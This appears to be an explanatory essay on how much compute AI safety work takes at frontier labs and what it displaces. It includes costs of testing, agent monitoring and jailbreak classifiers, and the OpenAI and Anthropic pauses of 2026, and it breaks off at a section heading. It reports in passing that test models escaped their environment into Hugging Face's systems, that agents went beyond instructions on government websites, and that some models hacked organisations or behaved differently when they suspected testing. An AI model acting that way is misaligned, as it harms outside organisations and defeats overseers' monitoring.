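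Labs may also run out of room to outbid others for chips. The world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's roughly quadrupled. In Epoch AI's illustration, Anthropic and OpenAI start with a combined 20 percent share and keep growing a third faster than the world, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent in five. By then they could take few chips from others and would have to wait for new chips to meet any new need. To keep up fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion, which Epoch AI thinks is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

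### Does cheaper compute make AI safer?

If supply catches up, compute gets cheaper and labs can afford more safety work, but also more powerful models, which may be harder to make safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a model of a race between developers to work out which effect is larger.

Each developer buys compute at a given price and divides it between performance and safety. A developer with better performance is more likely to win the race, but if anyone causes a disaster, everyone pays for it. The two outputs are

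performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ (performance)^θ

Safety here means the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so a value of 4 means a chance of 4 in 5. A and B are constants, and α and β describe how quickly extra compute improves results in each use. The key number is θ, which describes how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by c, its safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ).

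Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so each output grows with the square root of its compute. If θ is 0.5, a developer that doubles both its safety compute and its performance compute improves its odds of avoiding a disaster by 19 percent. If θ is 1.5, doubling both lowers those odds by 16 percent. To double performance compute in that case and keep its odds unchanged, the developer would have to multiply its safety compute by about 2.8.

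With identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is below α/β. This is the exact form of the returns-to-scale condition in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*. If θ is higher and a lab gives safety a constant share of a growing compute pool, no other use loses compute, but each generation of models is less safe than the last. The price rise when every lab wants more chips would then help a little, because it slows performance more than safety.

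The result is less simple when developers face different prices. A modest discount for one developer can make a disaster more likely, because it may make the race closer and push developers to be less careful. A very large discount makes the outcome safer, because rivals can barely compete and the favoured developer can be careful. Labs do face different costs. Google mostly runs its own chips, while Anthropic recently paid a premium for about half of its compute.

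Jensen and colleagues got these results by solving the model on a computer for particular values, and nobody knows the real value of θ. They had some evidence from a few benchmarks that safety improves with compute in a regular way, but far less evidence than for performance. They doubted that changing the price alone is a good way to improve safety, and thought discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work better.

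### How much the lenders will fund

Anthropic can pay for the coming year, since its cash and short-term investments are nearly twice the commitments due in that period. Later years will be harder to pay for. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once delivered, while third-quarter revenue was about $68 billion at an annual rate. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover Anthropic's spending commitments.

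Borrowing for the difference could be expensive. The investment firm Blackstone expects credit agencies to rate Anthropic BB+, just below investment grade, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth*. Suppliers are therefore guaranteeing some of the debt themselves. In the $63 billion deal for Broadcom chips, banks and Blackstone fund a new company that buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic can't pay, Broadcom covers any shortfall between the equipment's sale price and 72.5 percent of the debt, which could cost Broadcom up to about $43 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*.

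Anthropic can also pay Broadcom for some of its leases with up to $42 billion of notes that can turn into shares. The notes carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if the company misses its revenue conditions. Terms like these raise the real price of each chip above the rental price.

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, points out that supplier guarantees protect individual lenders but may concentrate risk in the wider financial system. The Bank of England warned about AI borrowing in November 2026. If lenders became nervous, expanding would become harder at the same time for every lab that relies on them.

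Safety compute would be hard to finance if that happens, because lenders expect revenue from customers to repay them and most safety work brings in none directly. Expanding the five deals by 5 percent to make room for safety would cost about $5 billion more a year. A lab that can't borrow any more has a fixed compute budget, so any compute it adds for safety displaces an equal amount of other work, even if chips are for sale.

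Weak demand could instead leave a lab with spare compute. About 80 percent of the $518 billion of spending in Anthropic's September draft was non-cancelable or payable whether or not the company used the compute, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. If Anthropic uses less than it promised Google, it has to pay the difference. Its customers have no such obligation, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If enough of them left, safety teams could use chips that Anthropic had to pay for anyway, without taking compute from the remaining customers. Anthropic might instead rent the spare chips to a rival, as SpaceX did, in which case using them for safety work would mean giving up the rent.

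## What safety work costs in compute and what it earns back

Safety work that needs very little compute displaces little other AI development, even at a lab that can't get more chips. A lab has a reason to buy chips for safety work that earns money. Labs rarely publish how much compute each kind of safety work needs or how much revenue it brings in, but scattered figures allow rough estimates.

### Testing before a release

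In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of the tests that US bills then under discussion would require. The largest AI companies would have to check, among other things, whether their models could hack critical infrastructure or help someone make a biological weapon. Two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, already ran similar tests on public models, and Alexander put their annual budgets at about $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a company, which would have to pay higher salaries. He estimated that training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add about a thousandth to the cost.

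People at AI labs told Alexander that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested it would total about 1 percent of training costs. Alexander expected the next round of requirements, such as outside audits, to add perhaps another 1 percent.

The figure for training now looks much too high. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and the final training runs for its released models used about a tenth of its research and development compute in 2024. If research and development still takes half of the spending and final runs take a tenth of that half, the final runs cost about $2.5 billion in 2026. A $25 million test budget would be 1 percent of that, ten times Alexander's fraction. But displacement depends on the whole compute bill, and $25 million is only 0.05 percent of $50 billion. Much of the $25 million would also go to staff rather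 than compute.

Safety tests will probably need more compute as models work for longer. In July 2026, OpenAI described an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. The model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed, so the company had to create new ones. One attempt at a realistic test of such a model may take days of inference, while an older test took a few minutes.

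In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan replies to Alexander that a company can't separate its testers from everyone else, because researchers who have to coordinate with them get through fewer rounds of experiments. Facebook's legal department employs about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 staff, or 2.5 percent, and Krishnan thinks it slows the business by far more than that. This is his impression, and he doesn't measure the slowdown. He grants that Facebook presumably thinks its lawyers prevent enough trouble to be worth it.

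Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of what delaying a release costs. Models released in the previous six months brought in over 80 percent of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). Revenue grew by almost half from the previous quarter, or about 3 percent a week. If all of that growth depended on new models, and every release had come a week later, the quarter's revenue of $17 billion would have been lower by about $500 million, which is 20 times Alexander's whole budget for tests.

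The true loss would be smaller because some customers would have bought more of the older models. Anthropic was also already selling nearly all the capacity it had for customers, so a new model raised revenue only if it earned more per chip-hour. Krishnan is probably still right that delay costs more than testing. But while a finished model waits for approval, the lab loses time and sales and can still use its compute to serve customers and run experiments.

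### Monitoring AI agents

Monitoring needs far more compute than testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring system uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors, though the share varies a lot between workloads. The system covers reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, such as a program that runs code. It also covers all tool use by Astra, a more capable model that OpenAI hadn't yet released. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of inference because a model has to attempt a task before training can reward its good attempts.

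OpenAI hasn't said what share of its total compute it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute, half of it for inference, and monitors half of that inference. At a 20 percent overhead, monitoring those 25 units would take 5 more, or 5 percent of the original total. Monitoring all of the lab's inference would take 10 more.

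The lab might run its agents less, since monitoring makes their work 20 percent more expensive. With a price elasticity of 0.5, it would cut the monitored work from 25 units to 22.8 and add 4.6 units of monitoring, for a total of 27.4. About half of the monitoring would therefore run on extra chips, and the other half would displace agents' work.

Monitoring also grows with the use of agents, even if it stays at 20 percent of the inference it covers. If inference rose to two thirds of the lab's compute and the lab monitored three quarters of it, monitoring would take compute equal to 10 percent of the lab's total. At Anthropic, safety research seems to take about 4 percent of total compute, which is 6 percent of the two thirds that goes to research and development.

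Investigating an incident costs much less. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Experts thought OpenAI's investigation probably used $4 million to $15 million of compute, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic's safety research seems to use about $17 million of compute in an ordinary week.

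### Classifiers on customers' requests

The best measurements of safety compute come from Anthropic's classifiers, which block jailbreaks, requests worded to trick a model into giving dangerous help, for instance with chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports the overhead of three versions. The first checked questions and answers separately and added 23.7 percent to compute costs. The second read each answer together with its question, which more than halved the number of successful attacks but added 50 percent. The current system adds about 1 percent.

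Most of the compute saving came from running the larger classifier less often. A first check now screens every exchange, and only the suspicious ones go to the larger classifier. The first check reuses numbers the model has already calculated while writing its answer, so it needs almost no compute of its own.

The table applies each overhead to the $2.38 billion that Anthropic spent on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, assuming that the company guards all of this traffic with classifiers and that the $2.38 billion did not already include their cost.

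| System | Extra compute | Extra cost over six months | Revenue left after serving costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifiers | none | none | 85.4% |
| First generation | 23.7% | $564 million | 81.9% |
| Question and answer together | 50% | $1.19 billion | 78.1% |
| Current system | about 1% | $24 million | 85.2% |

The first-generation classifiers would have cost more than all of Anthropic's safety research, which would have used about $360 million of compute in those six months if it made up 4 percent of the company's compute bill. The current system would cost about a fifteenth as much as the research. Anthropic calculated the 1 percent figure for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, a large and expensive model, and the percentage could be higher for a cheaper model.

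*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the improvement as a 40-fold cut in classifier compute from the version with the 50 percent overhead. The compute needed for agent monitoring probably won't fall as quickly. OpenAI's system also starts with detectors that use little compute and passes only suspicious activity to larger models, and its overhead is still 20 percent.

Classifiers that use less compute also let the same chips serve more customers. A set of chips that ran the first-generation classifiers on all its traffic could handle about 22 percent more requests after switching to the current ones. Anthropic says its low-compute check builds on its interpretability research, so in this case one kind of safety work reduced the compute that another kind needs.

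### Interpretability

In 2024, interpretability seemed likely to need enormous amounts of compute. Anthropic's team had searched the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet for *features*, patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, and thought it had probably found only a tiny fraction of them. The team wrote that finding them all, in every layer, would take much more compute than training the model had.

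In 2024, the final training runs for OpenAI's released models used 9.6 percent of its research and development compute. At a lab like that, a search that needed twice as much compute as training would have used about 19 percent. All safety work at Anthropic uses about 6 percent.

The tool sets that labs have released were much cheaper. Google DeepMind built more than 400 sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activity down into features, for its Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that this used over 20 percent of the compute that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ calculations, and one H100 running at half its rated speed would need about 35,000 hours to do a fifth of that. At $2 to $3 an hour, the compute would cost $70,000 to $105,000. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have done the work in just over a minute.

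Storage may have cost more than the chips. The team saved about 20 pebibytes of model activity to disk, which would cost roughly $450,000 a month at a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the successor tools for the Gemma 3 models needed about 110 petabytes of storage and over a trillion trained parameters. If compute rose in line with the number of parameters, the chips for the second set probably still cost less than $1 million. These sums exclude failed attempts and earlier experiments, which could multiply the total several times, but it would still be small for a large lab.

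Labs have since moved away from trying to find every feature. Different teams' maps of the same model disagreed, and the maps generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection, as Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, as it explains in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

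The 2024 statement is therefore probably a poor forecast of how much compute interpretability will take, but newer methods could still use a lot of compute if labs adopted them widely. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. Anthropic has used the tool in safety audits of two of its models before deploying them. Training it requires reinforcement learning on two copies of the model, and the trained tool writes hundreds of tokens to describe the activity at a single token. At 300 tokens each, describing every token of a 100,000-token transcript would mean generating 30 million tokens. Anthropic calls this impractical for long transcripts and for large-scale monitoring during training, and says it is working on versions that need less compute.

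Nobody seems to have published a figure for alignment training, which labs run as part of post-training.

### What the work earns back

Safety work has the most direct benefit when a lab can't use a model without it. OpenAI paused access to its long-running internal model after the unwanted behaviour, wrote new evaluations, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access under monitoring. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* quotes an OpenAI employee who wrote that the tests came "at expense to internal acceleration". But without the new safeguards, the company would have had to choose between leaving the model switched off and running it at a risk it had found too high.

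The safety work isn't responsible for everything the model did afterwards, since a less careful lab would have left it running. The gain is the value of using the model minus the harm it would probably have done without the safeguards. Nobody can measure that harm well.

Safety may also attract cautious customers. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst calls safety central to Anthropic's brand and warns that a failure could damage business customers' trust. The analyst also tells investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow releases or limit what the company can earn from its best models.

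Anthropic's safety research uses about $0.9 billion of compute a year. Tom's Hardware calculates that the company keeps about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. To cover the compute, Anthropic would need about $1.3 billion of extra revenue a year, or 2 percent of its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. This doesn't include safety researchers' salaries.

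Safety work could plausibly meet the 2 percent threshold, which is low for a company whose customers include banks and governments. But Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it was a year earlier, and a 2 percent effect would be undetectable in growth that fast. Customers also had many other reasons to buy.

If safety research brought in $1.3 billion, serving the new customers would take about $0.2 billion of compute. Together with the $0.9 billion of research compute, safety would add $1.1 billion to Anthropic's demand for chips. During a shortage, however, other customers would already be waiting, and Anthropic could serve the new ones only by giving less compute to others. Safety work can therefore pay for itself by attracting customers only if the lab has chips to serve them or if they will pay more than the customers already waiting.

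Some safety work improves the product. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic's researchers used their text-producing tool to find the training data responsible. Krishnan argues that much safety work is ordinary engineering like this, such as getting a model to do what the user asked and to stop inventing facts. A lab would do that work even if it weren't called safety, so it adds no compute demand beyond what the lab's product plans already include.

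Other safeguards cost sales. The first-generation classifiers raised the share of harmless requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. The current system refuses about 0.05 percent of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cites aggressive filtering of biology questions and the delayed release of the Mythos model as evidence of the company's commitment to safety. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi agrees that the decisions Amodei lists were costly, but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

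### What happens to margins when a lab absorbs the cost

OpenAI told The Register that it won't pass the cost of its monitoring on to customers, because the cost comes from internal research. It has to take the money from its investors or the chips from other work. OpenAI hasn't published detailed accounts, so this example uses Anthropic's for the first half of 2026. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute, or 55 percent of its revenue, and made an operating loss of $693 million, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

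If Anthropic had needed another 5 percent of compute for monitoring, it would have cost about $450 million. The table shows how its results would have changed.

| How Anthropic covers the monitoring | Compute bill | Operating loss | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| It buys extra chips | $9.40 billion | $1.14 billion | none, if the chips are available |
| It buys extra chips and raises prices by about 3% | $9.40 billion | about $0.69 billion | some customers may leave |
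| It takes chips from customers | $8.95 billion | up to $3.2 billion | customers wait longer |
| It takes chips from research | $8.95 billion | $0.69 billion | new models arrive later |

The loss in the third row is based on an average of about $5.50 in lost revenue per dollar of compute, which probably overstates the true loss.

Taking chips from research adds no cost to the current accounts, so a company about to sell shares has an obvious reason to prefer it to reporting a bigger loss or serving fewer customers. The cost comes later and could be large for a company that earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old.

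The choice also affects gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. Classifiers on customers' requests raise that cost and lower the margin, while monitoring internal agents counts as research spending and leaves it unchanged. OnlyCFO points out that Anthropic also records model development as research, and that its gross margin in the first half of 2026 would have been about 55.5 percent if half of its research spending counted as a cost of serving customers. An investor who looks only at gross margin would miss most of what a lab spends on safety.

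### Whether chips are the limit

Safety teams have complained about a lack of chips, most publicly at OpenAI, where leaders refused many of the Superalignment team's requests. Gemma Scope also states that the cost of training sparse autoencoders limited the ambition of interpretability research. Cost is a greater limit outside the labs. A hundred thousand dollars of compute is less than one researcher's salary at a lab that spends billions on compute, but it is a serious obstacle for a university group, which is one reason Google DeepMind gave its tools away.

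A shortage of ideas seems to have held back interpretability more than a shortage of chips. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes research on models that behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Years of ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models turned out to be basically useless for this work. Researchers succeeded by subtracting the model's activity on one prompt from its activity on another, which needs almost no compute. A thousand times as many chips wouldn't have helped a team using the wrong method, although Nanda adds that the research became possible only with more capable models, which took a lot of compute to train.

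Anthropic seems to have been short of people. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved more than 100 employees to safety and security projects in late 2026, as it postponed its next large training run. It had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams. Some of the reassigned employees lead senior technical teams. Moves like these can slow capability research without taking any chips from it, and the teams that lose people may use less compute for a while.

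The amount of compute safety work needs depends on the type of work. Monitoring and classifiers run on every request or action they cover, so compute is most of their cost once engineers have built them. In testing, delay and staff seem to matter more than compute. Interpretability has mostly needed better methods, although a good method that runs on every token could quickly use a lot of compute.

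AI agents may make chips the limit on research as well. At Anthropic, safety's share of the research compute that agents direct is already about twice its overall share. If agents can do more of the work that now needs a trained researcher, a lab can expand its safety research by adding chips, and a team with plenty of ideas would want as many as it could get. The agents would also need monitoring, which at OpenAI's rate would take one additional chip-hour for every five they used for inference.

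## What happened when labs moved compute into safety

In July 2023, OpenAI publicly promised compute to its Superalignment team, but the team got only a small part of it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed the training of new models while they strengthened their safeguards, and OpenAI said roughly how much compute it had moved to safety.

### OpenAI's pledge of 2023

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, it promised a fifth of the chips it had already secured, spread over four years, as Kahn reported. This was a fixed amount based on the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so chips it secured later didn't count, though headlines shortened the pledge to a fifth of the company's computing power. If a lab's compute triples every year, 20 percent of its 2023 stock is 6.7 percent of its stock after one year, 2.2 percent after two and 0.7 percent after three.

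The wording also left the timing open. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never gave the team clear rules for counting the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The table converts these schedules into numbers of chips, assuming that the "secured" compute was the fleet of about 103,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2023.

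| Schedule | Chips for the team (H100-equivalents) | Share of OpenAI's fleet, end of 2024 | Share of OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent in every year | 20,600 | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| 5 percent in every year | 5,150 | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 1 percent for three years, then 17 percent | 1,030, then 17,510 | 0.3% | 0.06% |

The amounts would be larger if OpenAI also counted chips it had ordered but not yet received, and smaller if it counted only chips running in July. Giving the team 20 percent every year would provide four times as much total compute as either of the other schedules. Even then, the team would have been using little more than 1 percent of OpenAI's fleet by the end of 2025.

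All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never had anything close to 20 percent. In April 2026, the New Yorker put the figure at 1 to 2 percent, which would have been enough for the first year on the slowest schedule in the table. But OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, and moved the roughly 25 remaining members to other groups, so the team could no longer receive the large final instalment.

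Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's request for comment. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, publicly supported their account after resigning, writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

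Keeping the promise would at first have left other teams with less compute. If the safety team had 1.5 percent of the fleet at the end of 2023 and OpenAI had raised this to 20 percent in one step, the share for all other uses would have dropped from 98.5 percent to 80 percent, a loss of nearly a fifth. But the fleet grew almost fourfold in 2024, and at that pace the other uses would have been back at their old level of compute in about seven weeks, on chips that OpenAI was buying anyway. They would have had about 5 percent less compute than without the pledge at the end of 2024, and about 1 percent less a year later.

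This fits poorly with the view that safety work raises total compute demand. OpenAI's fleet grew about sixteenfold in two years, yet a team to which it had publicly promised compute couldn't get a modest share of that growth. Kahn's sources described requests for capacity that OpenAI already had or was about to get, and none of them mentioned an order of chips for the team. Growth makes it easier for a lab to provide more safety compute, but somebody with authority still has to assign it.

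After Leike's criticism, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI would focus more on testing the models it was developing and less on theoretical ways to make future models safe.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The next large shift followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test got into the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the other work job by job to decide what could safely resume.

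On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most serious level in its safety rules. It slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to gather evidence that the models behaved well. The company said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

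When a safety team asks for more chips, small experiments are the most likely to lose compute. In this case, OpenAI stopped its largest run and continued the small ones because it was worried about what its most capable models might do, not to free chips.

Research as a whole doesn't seem to have slowed much. In mid-August, around the time of the pause, the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). AI agents probably explain much of the increase, as they had taken over a good deal of the troubleshooting. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reports that OpenAI counted 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work. The number of experiments doesn't account for their size, so researchers could have run more of them on less compute.

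Customers lost little in the short run. Altman said OpenAI still expected to launch new models soon and that the pause would affect later releases (Liu 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). The company released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

In August, OpenAI may have had a greater shortage of secure environments for running its models than of chips. A significant number of Astra jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to environments that met the new standard. OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs first, so capability work had to wait even if there were enough chips for both. Buying more chips wouldn't have shortened that wait, although more engineers might have.

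A pause is also different from a change in safety's share. Take a lab with 100 units of compute, of which 5 go to safety and 10 to the reinforcement learning runs that it pauses:

- If the 10 units sit idle, safety's share of the compute in use rises from 5 to 5.6 percent, although safety teams do no extra work.
- If other experiments get the 10 units, safety's share stays at 5 percent.
- If safety teams get them, the share triples to 15 percent, and falls back when the pause ends.

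OpenAI hasn't said what it did with the chips during those two weeks. In the example, a two-week pause affects less than 0.4 percent of the lab's compute for the year. A lasting change in the budget would matter far more.

### The 5 to 10 percent that OpenAI moved

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review that the company had moved 5 to 10 percent of its compute from training new models to safety. OpenAI had also said in August that it was increasing the compute it used to understand how its systems reason and act, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

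Of the published statements, Chen's comes closest to describing displacement directly. Chen specifies which use gained compute, which use lost it and how much moved, but not whether the percentage refers to all of OpenAI's compute or only its research compute, or how long the change will last.

OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If Chen was referring to total compute, the shift is worth about $50 million to $100 million a week. If Chen meant only research compute, and research still takes half of the total, the shift is worth about $25 million to $50 million a week. Anthropic's safety research seems to use about $17 million a week, so OpenAI's increase alone would exceed that on either reading. But OpenAI may define safety more broadly. Its monitoring system, which adds about 20 percent to the inference it covers, could account for a large part of the increase.

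The shift is also larger than the 2023 pledge. Five to 10 percent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 would be 85,000 to 170,000 H100-equivalents. That is four to eight times what the team would have had under the pledge's most generous schedule, or two to four times if Chen meant only research compute.

Unless the final training runs behind released models have grown a lot since 2024, much of the compute that OpenAI moved out of "training new models" must have come from experiments, reinforcement learning runs and models it never planned to release. In 2024, final runs took less than 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute, or about 5 percent of its total if research takes half. Taking 5 to 10 percent of the total from those runs would have left nothing for them.

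If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, then research that had 50 out of 100 units of compute and gave up 5 to 10 of them would slow by roughly 5 to 11 percent. A project that used to take a year would take about three to six weeks longer, or between ten days and three weeks longer on the narrower reading of Chen's figure. A lasting shift of this size would therefore delay research each year by about as much as a pause of a few weeks.

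Growth would soon give training as much compute as it had before the shift, though still less than it would have had without the shift. At a lab whose compute triples in a year, as OpenAI's spending was expected to do in 2026, total compute grows by 5 percent in 16 days and 10 percent in 32 days.

### When safety work holds up the training run

These figures may well overstate what training lost. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" and that scaling must be constrained by confidence in safety. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) expects AI progress to be limited increasingly by how far developers can trust their monitoring. If he is right, a lab can't start its largest training run until its safety teams have gathered enough evidence, so compute that helps them gather it faster also lets the run start sooner.

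Suppose a lab needs 60 unit-weeks of safety tests before it will start a training run, where a unit-week is one unit of compute used for a week. With 5 units, the safety teams take 12 weeks. If they also get the 10 units that the lab had set aside for the run, they take 4 weeks, and the run starts 8 weeks earlier.

The example assumes that tests run three times as fast on three times as many chips, which is true only if chips are the limit. Some of OpenAI's delay came from rebuilding its research environments, where engineers' time probably mattered more than chips. The argument also assumes that the lab's safety standard is fixed. Compared with a lab that would have started the run immediately, OpenAI lost time equal to the whole delay. Whether the extra safety compute displaced training or helped it depends on whether OpenAI would have held the run back anyway.

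Pachocki adds that progress on alignment and monitoring has usually been closely tied to general AI progress. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made early assistants better behaved and more useful, and advances in reasoning models made it possible to monitor models by reading their written reasoning. Some of the compute Chen described may therefore also produce better models, which would reduce the net loss to capability research.

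The essay also describes displacement within research. OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematics research with more focus, but doesn't prioritize this because it considers automated AI research and automated alignment research more urgent. Automated AI research is largely capability work, so the choice doesn't favor only safety.

### More pauses and a permanent cost

OpenAI stopped training its latest models again in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again. On 28 September it also halted the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers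 raised safety concerns.

By November, OpenAI had made some of these measures routine. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), each stage of a model's development now requires a safety review before the next can begin, which slows releases. Since August, the company had also extended its monitoring to cover its most advanced models in most internal and external settings, including all internal use with tools. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models also continuously try to break out of the research environment so that the company can find the environment's weak points.

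These measures use compute for as long as the models run, and the amount will rise as OpenAI uses more agents. The pauses were one-time delays. If OpenAI did add 5 to 10 percent of its compute to safety, ongoing work like this will probably keep the share from falling back.

OpenAI's total compute was growing throughout. The company had raised $122 billion earlier in 2026 and planned to spend much of it on infrastructure, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*. Brockman said in June, a month before the Hugging Face incident, that there wouldn't be enough compute in the world to meet all the demand. OpenAI had already raised the money and made its plans by then, so neither can have been a response to the new safety needs.

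### Anthropic's delay

In August 2026, while OpenAI was pausing its training, Anthropic at first saw no need to do the same, Constantin reported. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. It temporarily stopped some cyber tests and some high-risk training environments, and later resumed most of the training with better monitoring and isolation, according to *Axios* (2026), a summary of the American outlet's reporting by the Azerbaijani news agency Report.

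On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced a larger step in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports that Amodei called the delay proactive and said no safety or security incident had prompted it. Amodei considered six weeks substantial because the leading American labs are often only a few months apart.

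The same plan included transferring more than 100 employees to safety and security work. Anthropic also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and planned to move more of its research into similar environments. The company gave no figure for compute.

Restricted clusters may displace more work than their share of compute suggests. Anthropic can move chips in its shared pool to wherever they are most valuable. Chips in a restricted cluster are harder to lend briefly to customers or other research teams, so some may sit idle while other teams wait. The company would then need more chips to do the same work.

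The compute that Anthropic had meant to use for pre-training also became available for at least six weeks. The amount is unknown, but if final training runs take about a tenth of Anthropic's research and development compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, they cost about $300 million in an average six weeks at the spending rate of the third quarter of 2026. The true amount could be several times higher, because a pre-training run uses many chips at once. Anthropic's safety research would normally use only about $100 million of compute in six weeks, so safety teams would have found it hard to absorb all the extra compute at short notice.

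Some of the chips may have gone to customers, who were still waiting for capacity. At the company's average of about $5.50 in revenue, after sales and marketing costs, per dollar of serving compute, $300 million of compute would bring in at most about $1.6 billion. During a shortage, a lab can raise its revenue for a while by delaying a training run, but not by taking chips from customers.

The cost of the delay comes later. Under the assumptions that cap the cost of a one-week delay at $500 million, six-week release delays would cost at most about $2.8 billion in a quarter like the third. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models internally and publicly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

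Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period before it uses a newly trained model to research future models. This rule takes very little compute. If Anthropic trained a new best model every three months, its researchers would be unable to use the newest one about 15 percent of the time. They could use the previous model in the meantime, so their work would slow by less than 15 percent. A lab can therefore slow capability research without moving chips to safety, and the slowdown would not appear in its compute shares.

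Both labs, then, cut back on research before cutting back on serving customers. Gan recommends this for a lab like Anthropic, but neither company presented its decision as the result of such a calculation. The models in training were the source of the danger, so slowing their training was the obvious response. But KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes Amodei's view that a full stop would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

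### Whether the labs would have bought the chips anyway

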